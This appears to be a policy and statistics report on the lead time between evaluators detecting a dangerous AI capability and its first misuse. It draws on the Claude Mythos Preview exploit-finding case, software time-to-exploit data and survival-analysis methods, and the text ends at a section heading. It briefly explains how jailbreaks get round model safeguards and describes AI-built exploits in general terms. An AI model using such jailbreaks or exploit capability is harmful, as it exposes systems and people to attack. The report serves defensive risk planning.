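# Lead time between detecting a dangerous capability and its misuse

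## What lead time is and when a warning is useful

Lead time is the time between when defenders first detect a dangerous AI capability and when someone first misuses it. AI companies and government institutes test new models for abilities that could help an attacker, such as breaking into computer systems or making a pathogen. A worrying result gives defenders a chance to hold the model back, fix the weaknesses it could exploit or prepare for the harm. How useful the warning is depends on how the lead time compares with the time these responses take.

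Most of the relevant events happened with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of testing in which the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. On one set of Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system), while the company's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ability was a main reason for restricting the release.

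On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and gave some 40 companies and institutions access to it for defensive work. Members of a Discord chat group told Bloomberg that they gained access without permission the same day, according to Tech Brew (2026). Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that they had used the model ever since, but not for cyberattacks. By the day of the announcement, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found.

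| Event | Symbol | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| The capability first exists | C | By the time of the tests, early 2026 |
| Defenders detect it | D | During the month or so before 7 April |
| Word gets out | W | 7 April |
| People who might misuse it gain access | A | 7 April, for outsiders who reportedly attacked nobody |
| Somebody first misuses it | M | Depends on how one defines the capability |
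| An adequate defence is in place | P | Well after 7 April |

Detection delay, D − C, is the time the capability exists before defenders know of it. Lead time, L = M − D, runs from detection to misuse. Response time, R = P − D, runs from detection until the defence is in place. The events may not happen in the order the table lists them. For example, access can come before any public mention of the capability, and lead time is negative if misuse comes before detection.

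Dating M requires deciding what the capability is. In May 2026 Google's threat analysts identified attackers with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, which the analysts believed AI had helped develop. They called this a first and thought Mythos Preview was an unlikely source, according to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*. The attackers meant to use the exploit on a mass scale, but defenders detected and stopped the attack, according to OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026). In November, Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reported a case much closer to what Anthropic had seen in its tests. If the capability is "AI can help write an exploit for an unknown flaw", misuse had begun by May, provided a thwarted attack counts (it should,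 since the attacker had the ability and used it). If it is "AI can turn flaws into attacks without human help", November is the better date. These dates are six months apart, so a loosely worded requirement would leave that much of the lead time open to dispute.

A dangerous capability is a level of ability that any number of models may reach. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner points out that once one developer has reached a given level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, so restricting access to the first model only delays the spread. Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) uses a similar interval, which starts when AI companies tell governments about a capability. Both intervals end when malicious actors can obtain the capability. Lead time continues until the first misuse, so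 it also includes any time between when malicious actors can obtain the capability and when one of them misuses it.

Someone who wants a dangerous capability needs only one way to get it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists independent development, theft, leaks, access through intermediaries, releases by competitors, and distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. In Commey's model, each route opens at a random time with a constant rate, and the rates add up. If three routes would each take three years on average, the first of them opens after one year on average. An estimate based only on the most likely route will therefore be too long.

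### When a warning is actionable

A warning is actionable if

Pr(L > R) ≥ q,

where q is a level of confidence chosen beforehand. Both intervals start at detection, so L > R says only that protection arrives before misuse. The date of detection still matters, because defenders begin work when they learn of the problem and attackers, for the most part, keep to their own timetable. A month off the detection delay is usually a month more of lead time.

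In an invented case, an evaluator finds in March that a new model can guide an untrained person through seizing control of a common make of water-pump controller. The manufacturer starts on a fix the same day, but technicians have to visit every waterworks, and the last visit is in November. In August, somebody uses a rival model with the same ability to shut down a town's water supply. The lead time was five months and the response time was eight, so the warning was correct but came three months too late. If the model already had the ability the previous November, a test then would have given nine months of lead time, enough to complete the same eight months of work.

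One case can only go one way or the other, while a requirement has to hold across the cases that might occur. Comparing averages is not enough for that. Commey works out the probability for a developer that gives selected defenders a dangerous model first and releases it publicly later. Let defenders finish deploying their protection at rate μ, let adversaries obtain a substitute at rate λ, and let public release come after a time τ. If the two waiting times are independent and exponentially distributed (the event is equally likely to come in any month, however long one has already waited), the probability that protection comes first is

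μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With no public release at all, only the first factor remains. If adversaries then take twice as long as defenders on average, protection comes first two times in three. For a 90% chance, they would have to take nine times as long. These figures assume exponential waiting times, which vary widely; if the times varied less, a smaller ratio would be enough for a 90% chance. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average, adversaries need three months, and the developer holds the model back for a year. Protection then comes first in 11% of cases. Holding the model back indefinitely would raise that only to one in nine (11.1%), because nearly all the failures come from adversaries who find another route.

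The formula is the closest published match to the actionability condition, but it differs in two important ways. Commey measures time only until adversaries gain the capability, which is too pessimistic if they then take time to use it. The model also omits leaks from the selected defenders, which looks too optimistic after what happened on 7 April.

Independence is a doubtful assumption too, because the response can bring the misuse forward. When a software company publishes a fix, an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". Secrecy during the repair helps only while everyone involved keeps the flaw secret. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, planned to distribute the fix for a critical flaw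 before announcing the flaw. The embargo broke more than six hours early, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *The Hackening*.

The response time, R, also depends on what counts as an adequate defence. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes measures that prevent dangerous use, measures that block or soften the initial harm, and measures that limit the damage afterwards. For a hacking capability, these might be closing suspicious accounts, repairing software and restoring systems from backups. These measures take very different lengths of time, and the same measure can take longer for some organisations than for others. Xiao and colleagues note that medical devices and industrial control systems often wait for fixed maintenance windows, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that smaller firms may be unable to afford AI-based defences. Whoever sets a requirement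 therefore has to say which systems must be safe before R ends. Otherwise a developer can report a short response time by counting only its best-prepared customers.

### The basic terms

A **dangerous capability evaluation** tests whether an AI model can do things that would enable serious harm. In their basic set-up, Carlini and colleagues put the model in an isolated container with a program and its source code, asked it to find a security flaw, and let it experiment. Other tests yield a score. One used a five-step scale of how badly the model could break a program. The earlier Claude models almost never got past the second step, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten separate targets. A graded scale makes it possible to set an early-warning threshold, so that defenders start to act before a model's score reaches the dangerous level.

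A **vulnerability** is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver can report which parts of the data have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported part but not the start, and an attacker could crash the machine remotely by sending an invalid starting value. A **patch** is a change to the code that removes such a flaw.

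A **zero-day** is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about and that has no patch. An **N-day** is a publicly known vulnerability with a patch that some systems have not yet installed. The **patch gap** is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system. Xiao and colleagues attribute a large share of real-world harm to attacks during this gap.

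Research produces **dual-use findings**, which have legitimate uses but could also help someone cause harm. Work on how a virus spreads, for example, may help both vaccine developers and someone trying to start an outbreak. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a case outside biology. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to stop using master keys.

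Most commercial models have safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests. A **jailbreak** is an input that gets round these safeguards, for instance by presenting the request as part of a story. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests, so a person who has one does not need to find a new jailbreak for each request.

An **open-weight model** is one that anybody can download, run and modify, because its parameters, the numbers that training produces, are public. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and withdraw access, but it can do neither with downloaded copies, and a skilled user can remove their safeguards. Lambert (2026) judges in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from 2026, crossed the same threshold of hacking ability as Mythos Preview. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch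 gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users.

### Three precedents and how far they carry over

So far, few AI capabilities have both a known date of detection and a known date of first misuse, and the Mythos Preview case shows that even those dates can be unclear. Software vulnerabilities, dual-use findings in biology and jailbreaks have longer records. Software has by far the most cases, biology comes closest to the most serious harms, and jailbreaks involve AI models themselves.

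Comparisons with software security have misled people about AI. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for several months, calling this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it. One of them objected to the delay because software researchers often wait only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe, who recount the episode, reply that a month makes sense where a patch exists. A software fix often takes weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) extends the argument to the release of AI models and tentatively concludes that openness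 favours attackers more in AI than in software.

For hacking capabilities, the objection has lost some of its force since 2020, because the harm now passes through flaws that somebody can patch. But one patch fixes one vulnerability, while a model that finds flaws keeps finding more, and Carlini and colleagues had thousands waiting when they published. The clock also starts at a different point. Researchers usually measure time-to-exploit, the software figure nearest to lead time, from the public disclosure of a flaw or the release of its patch, when attackers can learn of it too. An evaluator can keep a result private for a while, so the lead time for an AI capability should be longer than the software record suggests.

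Nobody can recall a biological finding after publication, and the same is true of an open-weight model. Defence may also be slow or impossible. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine. But a published method helps only people with the skill to apply it, and an AI model can supply much of that skill. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. A biology paper may go unused for a long time only because few readers have the skill to apply it, so the delay is weak evidence that a similar AI capability would stay unused for as long.

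A jailbreak gives users access to a dangerous ability that an available model already has. The record therefore covers only the time from access to misuse, and omits the time a capability exists before the public can use it. The remedy also differs, because a company that hosts its model can block a known jailbreak for all users at once, but the model keeps the ability and another jailbreak could expose it.

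## Measuring the gap when many cases have no misuse yet

An analyst estimating lead time from any of these records has to decide which events mark the start and end of the interval and which cases to count. These decisions can greatly change the estimate. For attacks on software, Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* puts the mean time-to-exploit at −7 days, while TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports the security firm Flashpoint's average of 44 days.

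### Where the clock starts and stops

Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw on 1 March, reports it to the manufacturer on 15 March and publishes it on 1 June, and the first attack comes on 11 June. The attack comes 102 days after discovery, 88 after the report and 10 after publication. Only the 102 days are lead time, but usually only the publication date can be looked up. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 software flaws with evidence of exploitation. They could date the public disclosure for 98% of the flaws, the discovery for fewer than one in ten, and the report to the manufacturer for none. Nearly all the discovery dates were the days when Red Hat, a software distributor, learned of the flaw, and more than half fell after the public disclosure.

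People who keep flaws secret have better records of when they were discovered. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) used data on 207 privately held exploits, many with the day of discovery. Discovery is the right starting point for measuring lead time, but Ablon studied how long a flaw stays hidden from everyone else, not how long it goes without misuse.

Even the publication date is unreliable. Many analysts use the date on which a flaw appeared in CVE, the standard public list of software flaws. Jericho, who works on a rival commercial database, objects in *Zero Day Clock* (2026) that CVE does not record when a flaw first became public. One entry with a 1999 identifier covers a flaw disclosed in 1983. If an attack falls between the disclosure and the CVE entry, a known flaw looks like a zero-day. The recorded date can also be too early. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a 2026 flaw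 that was given the date of a 2024 advisory because the publisher had added it to that document. This made its interval from disclosure to patch 744 days instead of 21.

Lead time can be measured to the appearance of a working exploit, the first attack or widespread attack. The first two are easy to confuse. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy initially counted 458 flaws as exploited before disclosure, then noticed that one of their data feeds had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. After they corrected this, 86 remained.

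First attacks and widespread attacks can also be far apart. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study in which Bilge and Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Once the flaws were public, the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives three possible dates for a more recent campaign against users of Oracle's business software: suspicious activity on 10 July 2025, exploitation by 9 August, and a wave of extortion emails in late September. Lead time ends at the first misuse, which is the right choice where one quiet intrusion does the damage and a cautious one where most of the harm comes from mass attacks.

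Often the only date available for an attack is the day a catalogue listed the flaw it used. Several organisations keep catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are flaws with evidence of real attacks. Of the 3,756 exploitation dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy assembled, 2,401 were KEV listing dates. Only 875 came from someone detecting an attack first-hand, mostly with decoy computers. A listing comes an unknown time after the attack, so an interval that ends at a listing is usually too long.

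### Counting the cases without misuse

Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, followed 75,807 software flaws and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them. The median time to publication for those 3,164 was two days, but only about 4% of all the flaws had public code within a year. Someone who has just learned of a new flaw doesn't know whether exploit code will be published for it, so two days is a poor forecast for a flaw that will most likely never have a public exploit.

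The useful comparison is with findings that looked equally serious on the day of detection, whatever happened to them afterwards. Counting every recorded flaw would make the lead time look reassuringly long, since most are of little interest to attackers. Analysts also lose cases when they clean their data. ZeroDayClock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide*, which explains how a website tracks time-to-exploit, discards any flaw attacked more than 180 days before publication, because such early dates usually come from CVE entries assigned late. The rule would also discard genuine cases like those Bilge and Dumitraş studied, in which attacks began an average of 312 days before disclosure.

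If nobody has misused a finding by day 200, the analyst knows only that its lead time is more than 200 days. Statisticians call this a censored case. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes the methods developed for it. The most common is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which uses each case for as long as researchers observed it.

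In an invented example of ten findings, misuse came on days 1, 3, 10, 30 and 90 for five of them. For the other five, observers had seen no misuse when they stopped watching on days 60, 120, 200, 365 and 365. For each day with a misuse, the method calculates what share of the findings still under observation got through that day without misuse, then multiplies the running product by that share.

| Day | What happened | Findings still under watch | Calculation | Share without misuse |
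|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse | 10 | 1 × 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | Misuse | 9 | 0.9 × 8/9 | 80% |
| 10 | Misuse | 8 | 0.8 × 7/8 | 70% |
| 30 | Misuse | 7 | 0.7 × 6/7 | 60% |
| 60 | Watching ends for one finding | 6 | No change | 60% |
| 90 | Misuse | 5 | 0.6 × 4/5 | 48% |

No misuse occurs after day 90, so the share stays at 48% while the last four findings leave the sample. The median is the first day on which the share is 50% or lower, which here is day 90. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) applies the same convention to software flaws. Counting only the five misused findings would give a median of 10 days, and treating each open case as misused on its last day of observation would give 75.

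Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95% confidence interval for the share without misuse at day 90 runs from about 16% to 80%. If nobody had misused the fifth finding on day 90, the curve would have stopped at 60%, too high to give a median.

The method also assumes that findings which leave the sample early are no more dangerous than those that stay. This assumption can easily fail because defenders tend to repair the worst flaws first, and once every system has the repair, nobody can misuse the flaw. The cases still under watch are then the milder ones, so the estimated gap is too long.

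### Misuse that nobody sees, or sees late

Suppose that on day 20 somebody misused the finding with the 120-day record, and nobody noticed. Correcting this one record would cut the estimated median lead time for the ten findings from 90 days to 30.

It is hard to say how much misuse goes unseen. *Ties at the Top* (2026) cautions that a flaw may have been exploited even if it is not on a KEV list. Charrier and colleagues think their count of attacks on routers and similar equipment is too low, because most of these devices cannot run the usual detection software.

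Cases discovered late show up as revisions to earlier counts. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) gave Google's count of zero-days that attackers used in 2023 as 97. *Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked 75 actively exploited zero-day flaws in 2024* (Paganini, 2025) reported a revised count of 98 for 2023, and by March 2026 Charrier and colleagues put it at 100. This 3% increase is small, but it includes only the cases that somebody eventually found.

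Missing misuse or spotting it late makes lead time look longer than it is, while dropping cases with no misuse yet makes it look shorter. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### Why recent cases look fast

If a dangerous capability was detected last month, any misuse since then must have followed within a month. Epidemiologists call data on such gaps right-truncated when the sample contains only cases in which the event has already happened. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* gives the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Those whose symptoms began on 31 March could be in the sample only if they died in less than five days.

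The error can be large enough to change policy. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimated the time from infection to symptoms from 65 early COVID-19 cases. The mean was 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with one. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, note that the uncorrected figures implied a 10-day quarantine would catch 99% of cases, while the corrected figures implied that 14 days were needed.

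The same thing happens with software. ZeroDayClock groups exploited flaws by year and gives a median time-to-exploit of 771 days for 2018 and zero for 2025. At the site's audit in May 2026, the flaws from 2025 were at most about 16 months old, so their median could not have been 771 days, however slowly attackers exploited them.

The gap can look too long for older flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) opened its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue only in November 2021, so any flaw published before then has a late listing date. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) used a European catalogue with almost the same contents and found that the median time from publication to listing fell from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023. Mayoral-Vilches warns about late listing but wrongly treats the 2021 figure as unaffected.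 A flaw published in mid-April 2021 could not have entered CISA's catalogue in under 202 days, even if attacks began at once. The fall from 24 days to 5 is better evidence of a shrinking gap, because the catalogue already existed and the 2023 flaws had had at least two and a half years to be exploited and listed.

Grouping cases by the date of misuse, rather than the date of detection, causes another problem when the number of new findings is rising. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from CVE publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days among known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) added in 2025 to 80 among those added in the first half of 2026. Garrity concludes that attackers are getting faster. But the number of newly published flaws rose by 45% over the previous half-year, so more of the flaws available to attackers were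 recent, and the median could have fallen even if attackers were no faster. Grouping Garrity's data by publication date shows that attackers exploited about 200 new flaws within 31 days, roughly as many as in 2024 and 2025, out of a much larger number published. The chance that any one new flaw would be exploited within a month had therefore fallen, at least on the evidence then available.

### Why averages mislead

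Most lead times in these records are short, a few are very long and some are negative. The long ones pull the mean well above the median. Householder and colleagues found a median of two days and a mean of 91. Tenable, a security company, found that flaws took a median of 10 days to reach CISA's catalogue and a mean of 50.

Negative values make an average even more misleading, because they cancel out positive ones. If attackers exploit 40% of flaws 60 days before the patch and 60% of them 28 days after it, the mean is about −7 days. Anyone who patched within four weeks would still avoid most of the attacks, even though the mean is negative. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore report negative and positive values separately. After they set aside doubtful dates, 69 flaws had evidence of exploitation before disclosure, by a median of about four days, and 2,389 had it afterwards, by a median of 298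 days. The true figure for the second group is probably lower, because most of its dates are catalogue dates.

Leaving out late cases can even turn a positive average negative. StackHawk (2026), another security company, concedes that a partial year leaves out slow attacks but argues that this can only pull the average towards zero. In an invented counterexample, two of five flaws are attacked 10 and 5 days before publication, and the other three are attacked 20, 60 and 200 days after it. The median is 20 days and the mean is 53. An analyst who looks 10 days after publication sees only the two negative values, and gets −7.5 days for both the median and the mean.

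The size of a negative lead time hardly matters for planning, because defenders are too late whether misuse began a day or a year before detection. Analysts can count all such cases as misuse on day zero, which makes the Kaplan-Meier curve start below 100%.

### When there is no misuse at all

Some records contain no known misuse, which is the situation for many dangerous findings in biology. There is then no median to estimate, but the absence of misuse still limits how high the rate can be. Suppose misuse strikes each finding at a constant yearly rate λ, and observers have watched for a total of T case-years, where one case-year is one finding watched for one year. The probability of seeing no misuse is

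e^(−λT).

The probability of seeing no misuse in T case-years, e^(−λT), equals 5% when λT = ln 20, or very nearly 3. If the yearly rate λ were above 3/T, observers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one misuse, so 3/T is the 95% upper bound on the rate. For example, twelve findings watched for five years each make 60 case-years. If none was misused, the bound is 3/60 = 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance per finding per year.

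This is the rule of three, which drug-safety researchers use for side effects that no patient has yet had. *Missing data as data* attributes it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 3 is for 95% confidence, and it becomes 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, for any count of zero, how thoroughly people looked and how many cases they followed for how long. If observers would notice only half of all misuse, the bound doubles to 6/T. Because the bound assumes a constant rate, sixty findings watched for one year give the same bound as six watched for ten years, but they provide no evidence about misuse after the first year.

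### Planning on the short end

A defender whose response takes as long as the median lead time will be too late about half the time. The condition for an actionable warning, Pr(L > R) ≥ q, depends on the share of cases that end in misuse before the response is ready. With q at 90%, the response must be ready before more than a tenth of the findings have been misused. In the ten-finding example, it must therefore take less than three days. A ten-day response would come before misuse 70% of the time, and a 90-day response 48% of the time.

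Garrity's figures for early 2026 show that a median is of little use for planning. The median was 80 days, but 23% of the exploited flaws had evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, so no response that began at publication could have met a 90% requirement. To meet it, defenders would have had to learn of the flaws earlier.

Cases with no misuse yet have little effect on estimates for short lead times. To estimate the chance of misuse within 30 days, an analyst only needs to have watched each finding for 30 days. Small dating errors matter much more, though. In 89 of the 455 cases where Bonhomme and Dulaunoy compared exploitation and patch dates, both fell on the same day and they could not tell which came first.

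Showing that early misuse is rare also takes a fair number of cases. The rule of three works for counts as well as case-years, so if none of n findings was followed by misuse, the 95% upper bound on the chance of misuse is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that misuse follows no more than a tenth of findings within 30 days, an analyst needs 29 comparable findings with no misuse in that time, or 46 if one was followed by misuse. Showing the same for a twentieth of findings takes 59 with no misuse.

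## Estimating the gap from software vulnerabilities

The longest-running record of time-to-exploit comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. Its average was 63 days for 2018 and 2019, then fell to 44 and later to 32. *Google Mandiant: Time-to-Exploit Falls, Zero Day Exploits Rise* (Breaker Rolfe, 2024) reports a fall to five days for 2023, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 for 2025. As a forecast, the latest averages, which leave defenders no time at all, are too pessimistic for most flaws but about right for the ones attackers want most.

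### How Mandiant builds its average

Mandiant counts the days from the release of a patch to the first known attack for each flaw that it knows attackers have exploited. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, covers 138 such flaws disclosed in 2023. Attackers exploited 97 of them before a patch existed and 41 only afterwards. The sample excludes flaws with no known exploitation, so the average does not measure how likely an attack is.

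A few cases can also change the average substantially. Mandiant excluded 15 of the 138 flaws from its 2023 average as statistical outliers, and acknowledged that including them would have raised the average from five days to 47. Unless Mandiant excluded outliers from earlier years in the same way, much of the apparent fall from 32 days to five comes from excluding those 15 flaws.

The average also moves when the mix of cases changes, even if no attacker gets faster or slower. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google counted 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025, eight of them zero-days. From January to August 2026 it counted 18 a month, 11 of them zero-days. The zero-day share fell from about 76% to 61%, while the number of N-days nearly tripled, from 2.5 a month to seven. Mandiant's average for 2026 could therefore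 rise and look like an improvement, even though attackers exploited more flaws of both kinds.

At 11 a month, zero-days would total about 130 in a full year, which is more than the marginal increase Woollacott describes. Charrier and colleagues report 100 in 2023, the previous record, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

The spread of exploitation times in the 2023 cases is more useful than the average. CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 12% of the N-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, and took more than six months to exploit only two. These percentages exclude the 97 zero-days, which make up the rest of the sample.

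| Time since the patch | N-days exploited by then (of 41) | All flaws exploited by then (of 138) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | None | 97 (70%) |
| One day | 5 (12%) | 102 (74%) |
| One week | 12 (29%) | 109 (79%) |
| One month | 23 (56%) | 120 (87%) |
| Six months | 39 (95%) | 136 (99%) |

The relevant column depends on who found the flaw first. Defenders often learn of a zero-day because somebody has attacked with it, so the lead time is negative. An evaluator who finds a dangerous capability before anyone has used it is more like a software company that fixes a flaw before any attack, so the N-day column is the closer comparison. Even in that column, a one-day response would have been too late for 12% of the flaws. The zero-days still matter, because an evaluator can rarely be sure that nobody else already has the capability.

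### Why the 2026 figures range from hours to months

VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, covers a much wider range of flaws than Mandiant. Garrity groups the newly exploited flaws by how long ago they were published, which shows why the median fell from 120 days to 80.

| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
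|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year | 36% | 30% |

By day 31, attackers had exploited 38% of the flaws in the 2025 group and 39% of those in the 2026 group. The median fell mainly because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were more than a year old, so the drop made almost no difference to a defender who can respond within a month.

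The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports a much shorter time, with the median from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA falling from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. Over the same year, the number of newly disclosed serious flaws (those scoring at least 7 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale) with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146. The five-day figure fits with other counts of CISA's catalogue. In a summary of its annual security report, Microsoft (2026) notes that CISA listed more than 110 flaws between November 2025 and May 2026, most of them within a week of disclosure.

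Microsoft's summary also reports a median of under 24 hours "from discovery in the wild to weaponisation". This figure does not measure the time to first misuse. Weaponisation means turning a flaw into a working attack tool, which is a step before an attack, and "in the wild" usually means in real attacks, in which case somebody was already exploiting the flaw when it was discovered. For the time from disclosure to exploitation, the same summary gives "single-digit days". It also reports a median of 5.3 hours before the first attempted attack on a newly started container, a packaged piece of software running on a server. That time is measured from when a system goes online, so it shows how constantly attackers scan the internet, and the flaws they try may have been public for years.

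| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Patch released | First known exploitation | Exploited flaws that Mandiant tracks | Mean of −7 days (estimate) |
| Garrity | Flaw published | Earliest evidence of exploitation | 495 newly exploited flaws of any age | Median of 80 days |
| Rapid7 | Flaw published | Listing by CISA | Flaws in CISA's catalogue | Median of 5.0 days |
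| Microsoft | Discovery in the wild | Working attack tool | Not stated | Median under 24 hours |

Old flaws account for some of the difference between 80 days and five. Removing the 148 flaws in VulnCheck's 2026 group that had been public for more than a year leaves 347. Attackers had exploited 191 of those by day 31, so the median drops from 80 days to less than a month. Rapid7's figures probably contain few old flaws, since its report is about newly disclosed ones. A count limited to flaws published and listed in the same year would also miss flaws that attackers were slow to exploit, so its median would be too short.

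The rest of the difference comes from the kind of software. A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in content management systems, which are programs for running websites, and many of those were in WordPress add-ons. CISA's catalogue is far more selective. VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 61 of the 495 flaws on decoy computers it runs to attract them, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Attackers may take months to exploit a flaw in an obscure website add-on, but less than a week to exploit one in a widely used corporate product. Garrity found that attackers were quickest to exploit flaws in security tools, developer tools, desktop applications and the systems companies use to manage their devices, and attributes this to how widely companies deploy these products and how much access they give.

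The negative average from Mandiant concerns a still narrower group. The three flaws Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days in internet-facing business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups were exploiting the flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch came out in late July, and that three more started afterwards. Attackers first exploited these products before a patch was available, but many of the victims still had time to install it before other attackers arrived.

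In a case from February 2026, an AI research agent built by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Although defenders found the flaw first, Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of public disclosure and five more within seven days (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*).

### Most flaws are never seen exploited

These medians leave out the great majority of flaws. According to Garrity, there were 1.4% as many newly exploited flaws as newly published ones in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) counts nearly 40,000 flaws published in the first half of 2026, which would make the ratio for that period about 1.2%.

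The 1.4% doesn't measure the chance that attackers will eventually exploit a given flaw, because many of the 495 exploited flaws were years old, from a time when researchers published far fewer. Attackers have also had little time to work through the many new ones. If they eventually exploit the same share of the 2026 flaws as of earlier ones, the ratio will rise again. The older figure of 2.7% may therefore be closer to the long-run chance, and the true chance is higher still if much exploitation goes undetected.

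The share of flaws exploited also depends on who is counting. Greig reports that Google knew of 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited from January to August 2026. CISA counted more than 67,000 new flaws by late September, which puts the share at roughly 0.2%. This is much lower than VulnCheck's share because Google's analysts track fewer of the minor products.

For planning, the chance of exploitation and its timing have to go together. Let p be the chance that attackers ever exploit a flaw, and let S(t) be the share of exploited flaws that they have not yet exploited t days after publication. The chance that nobody has exploited the flaw by day t is then

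1 − p × (1 − S(t)).

With VulnCheck's figures for early 2026, p is 1.4% and S(31) is 61%, so the chance of exploitation within a month is about 0.5%. A direct count gives the same result, since attackers exploited about 200 of the nearly 40,000 new flaws within 31 days. Defenders who took a month to respond to a randomly chosen flaw would therefore act before it was exploited about 99.5% of the time.

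The flaws that people worry about have a much higher p than randomly chosen ones. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) concludes that exploitation concentrates in a small, high-impact group, and Rapid7 says attackers look for flaws that need no password, work every time and let them steal data quickly. If the timing is as in VulnCheck's sample, a one-month response meets a 90% requirement only when p is below about 26%. With the timing of Mandiant's 2023 sample, p has to be below 11.5%. If exploitation is certain, the requirement is out of reach in Mandiant's sample, as it is in VulnCheck's, because attackers had exploited 70% of Mandiant's flaws before the patch.

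The choice of p matters more than the choice between the published medians. An evaluator who calls a capability dangerous has judged that it has the features that attract attackers, so 1.4% is much too low. But 100% is probably too high, because many alarming flaws never lead to a known attack. Anyone who uses the low figure should explain why attackers would not be interested in the capability.

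### What happens before a flaw is public

The recent figures mostly leave out the time before a flaw or its patch becomes public. Three older studies give some data on that period.

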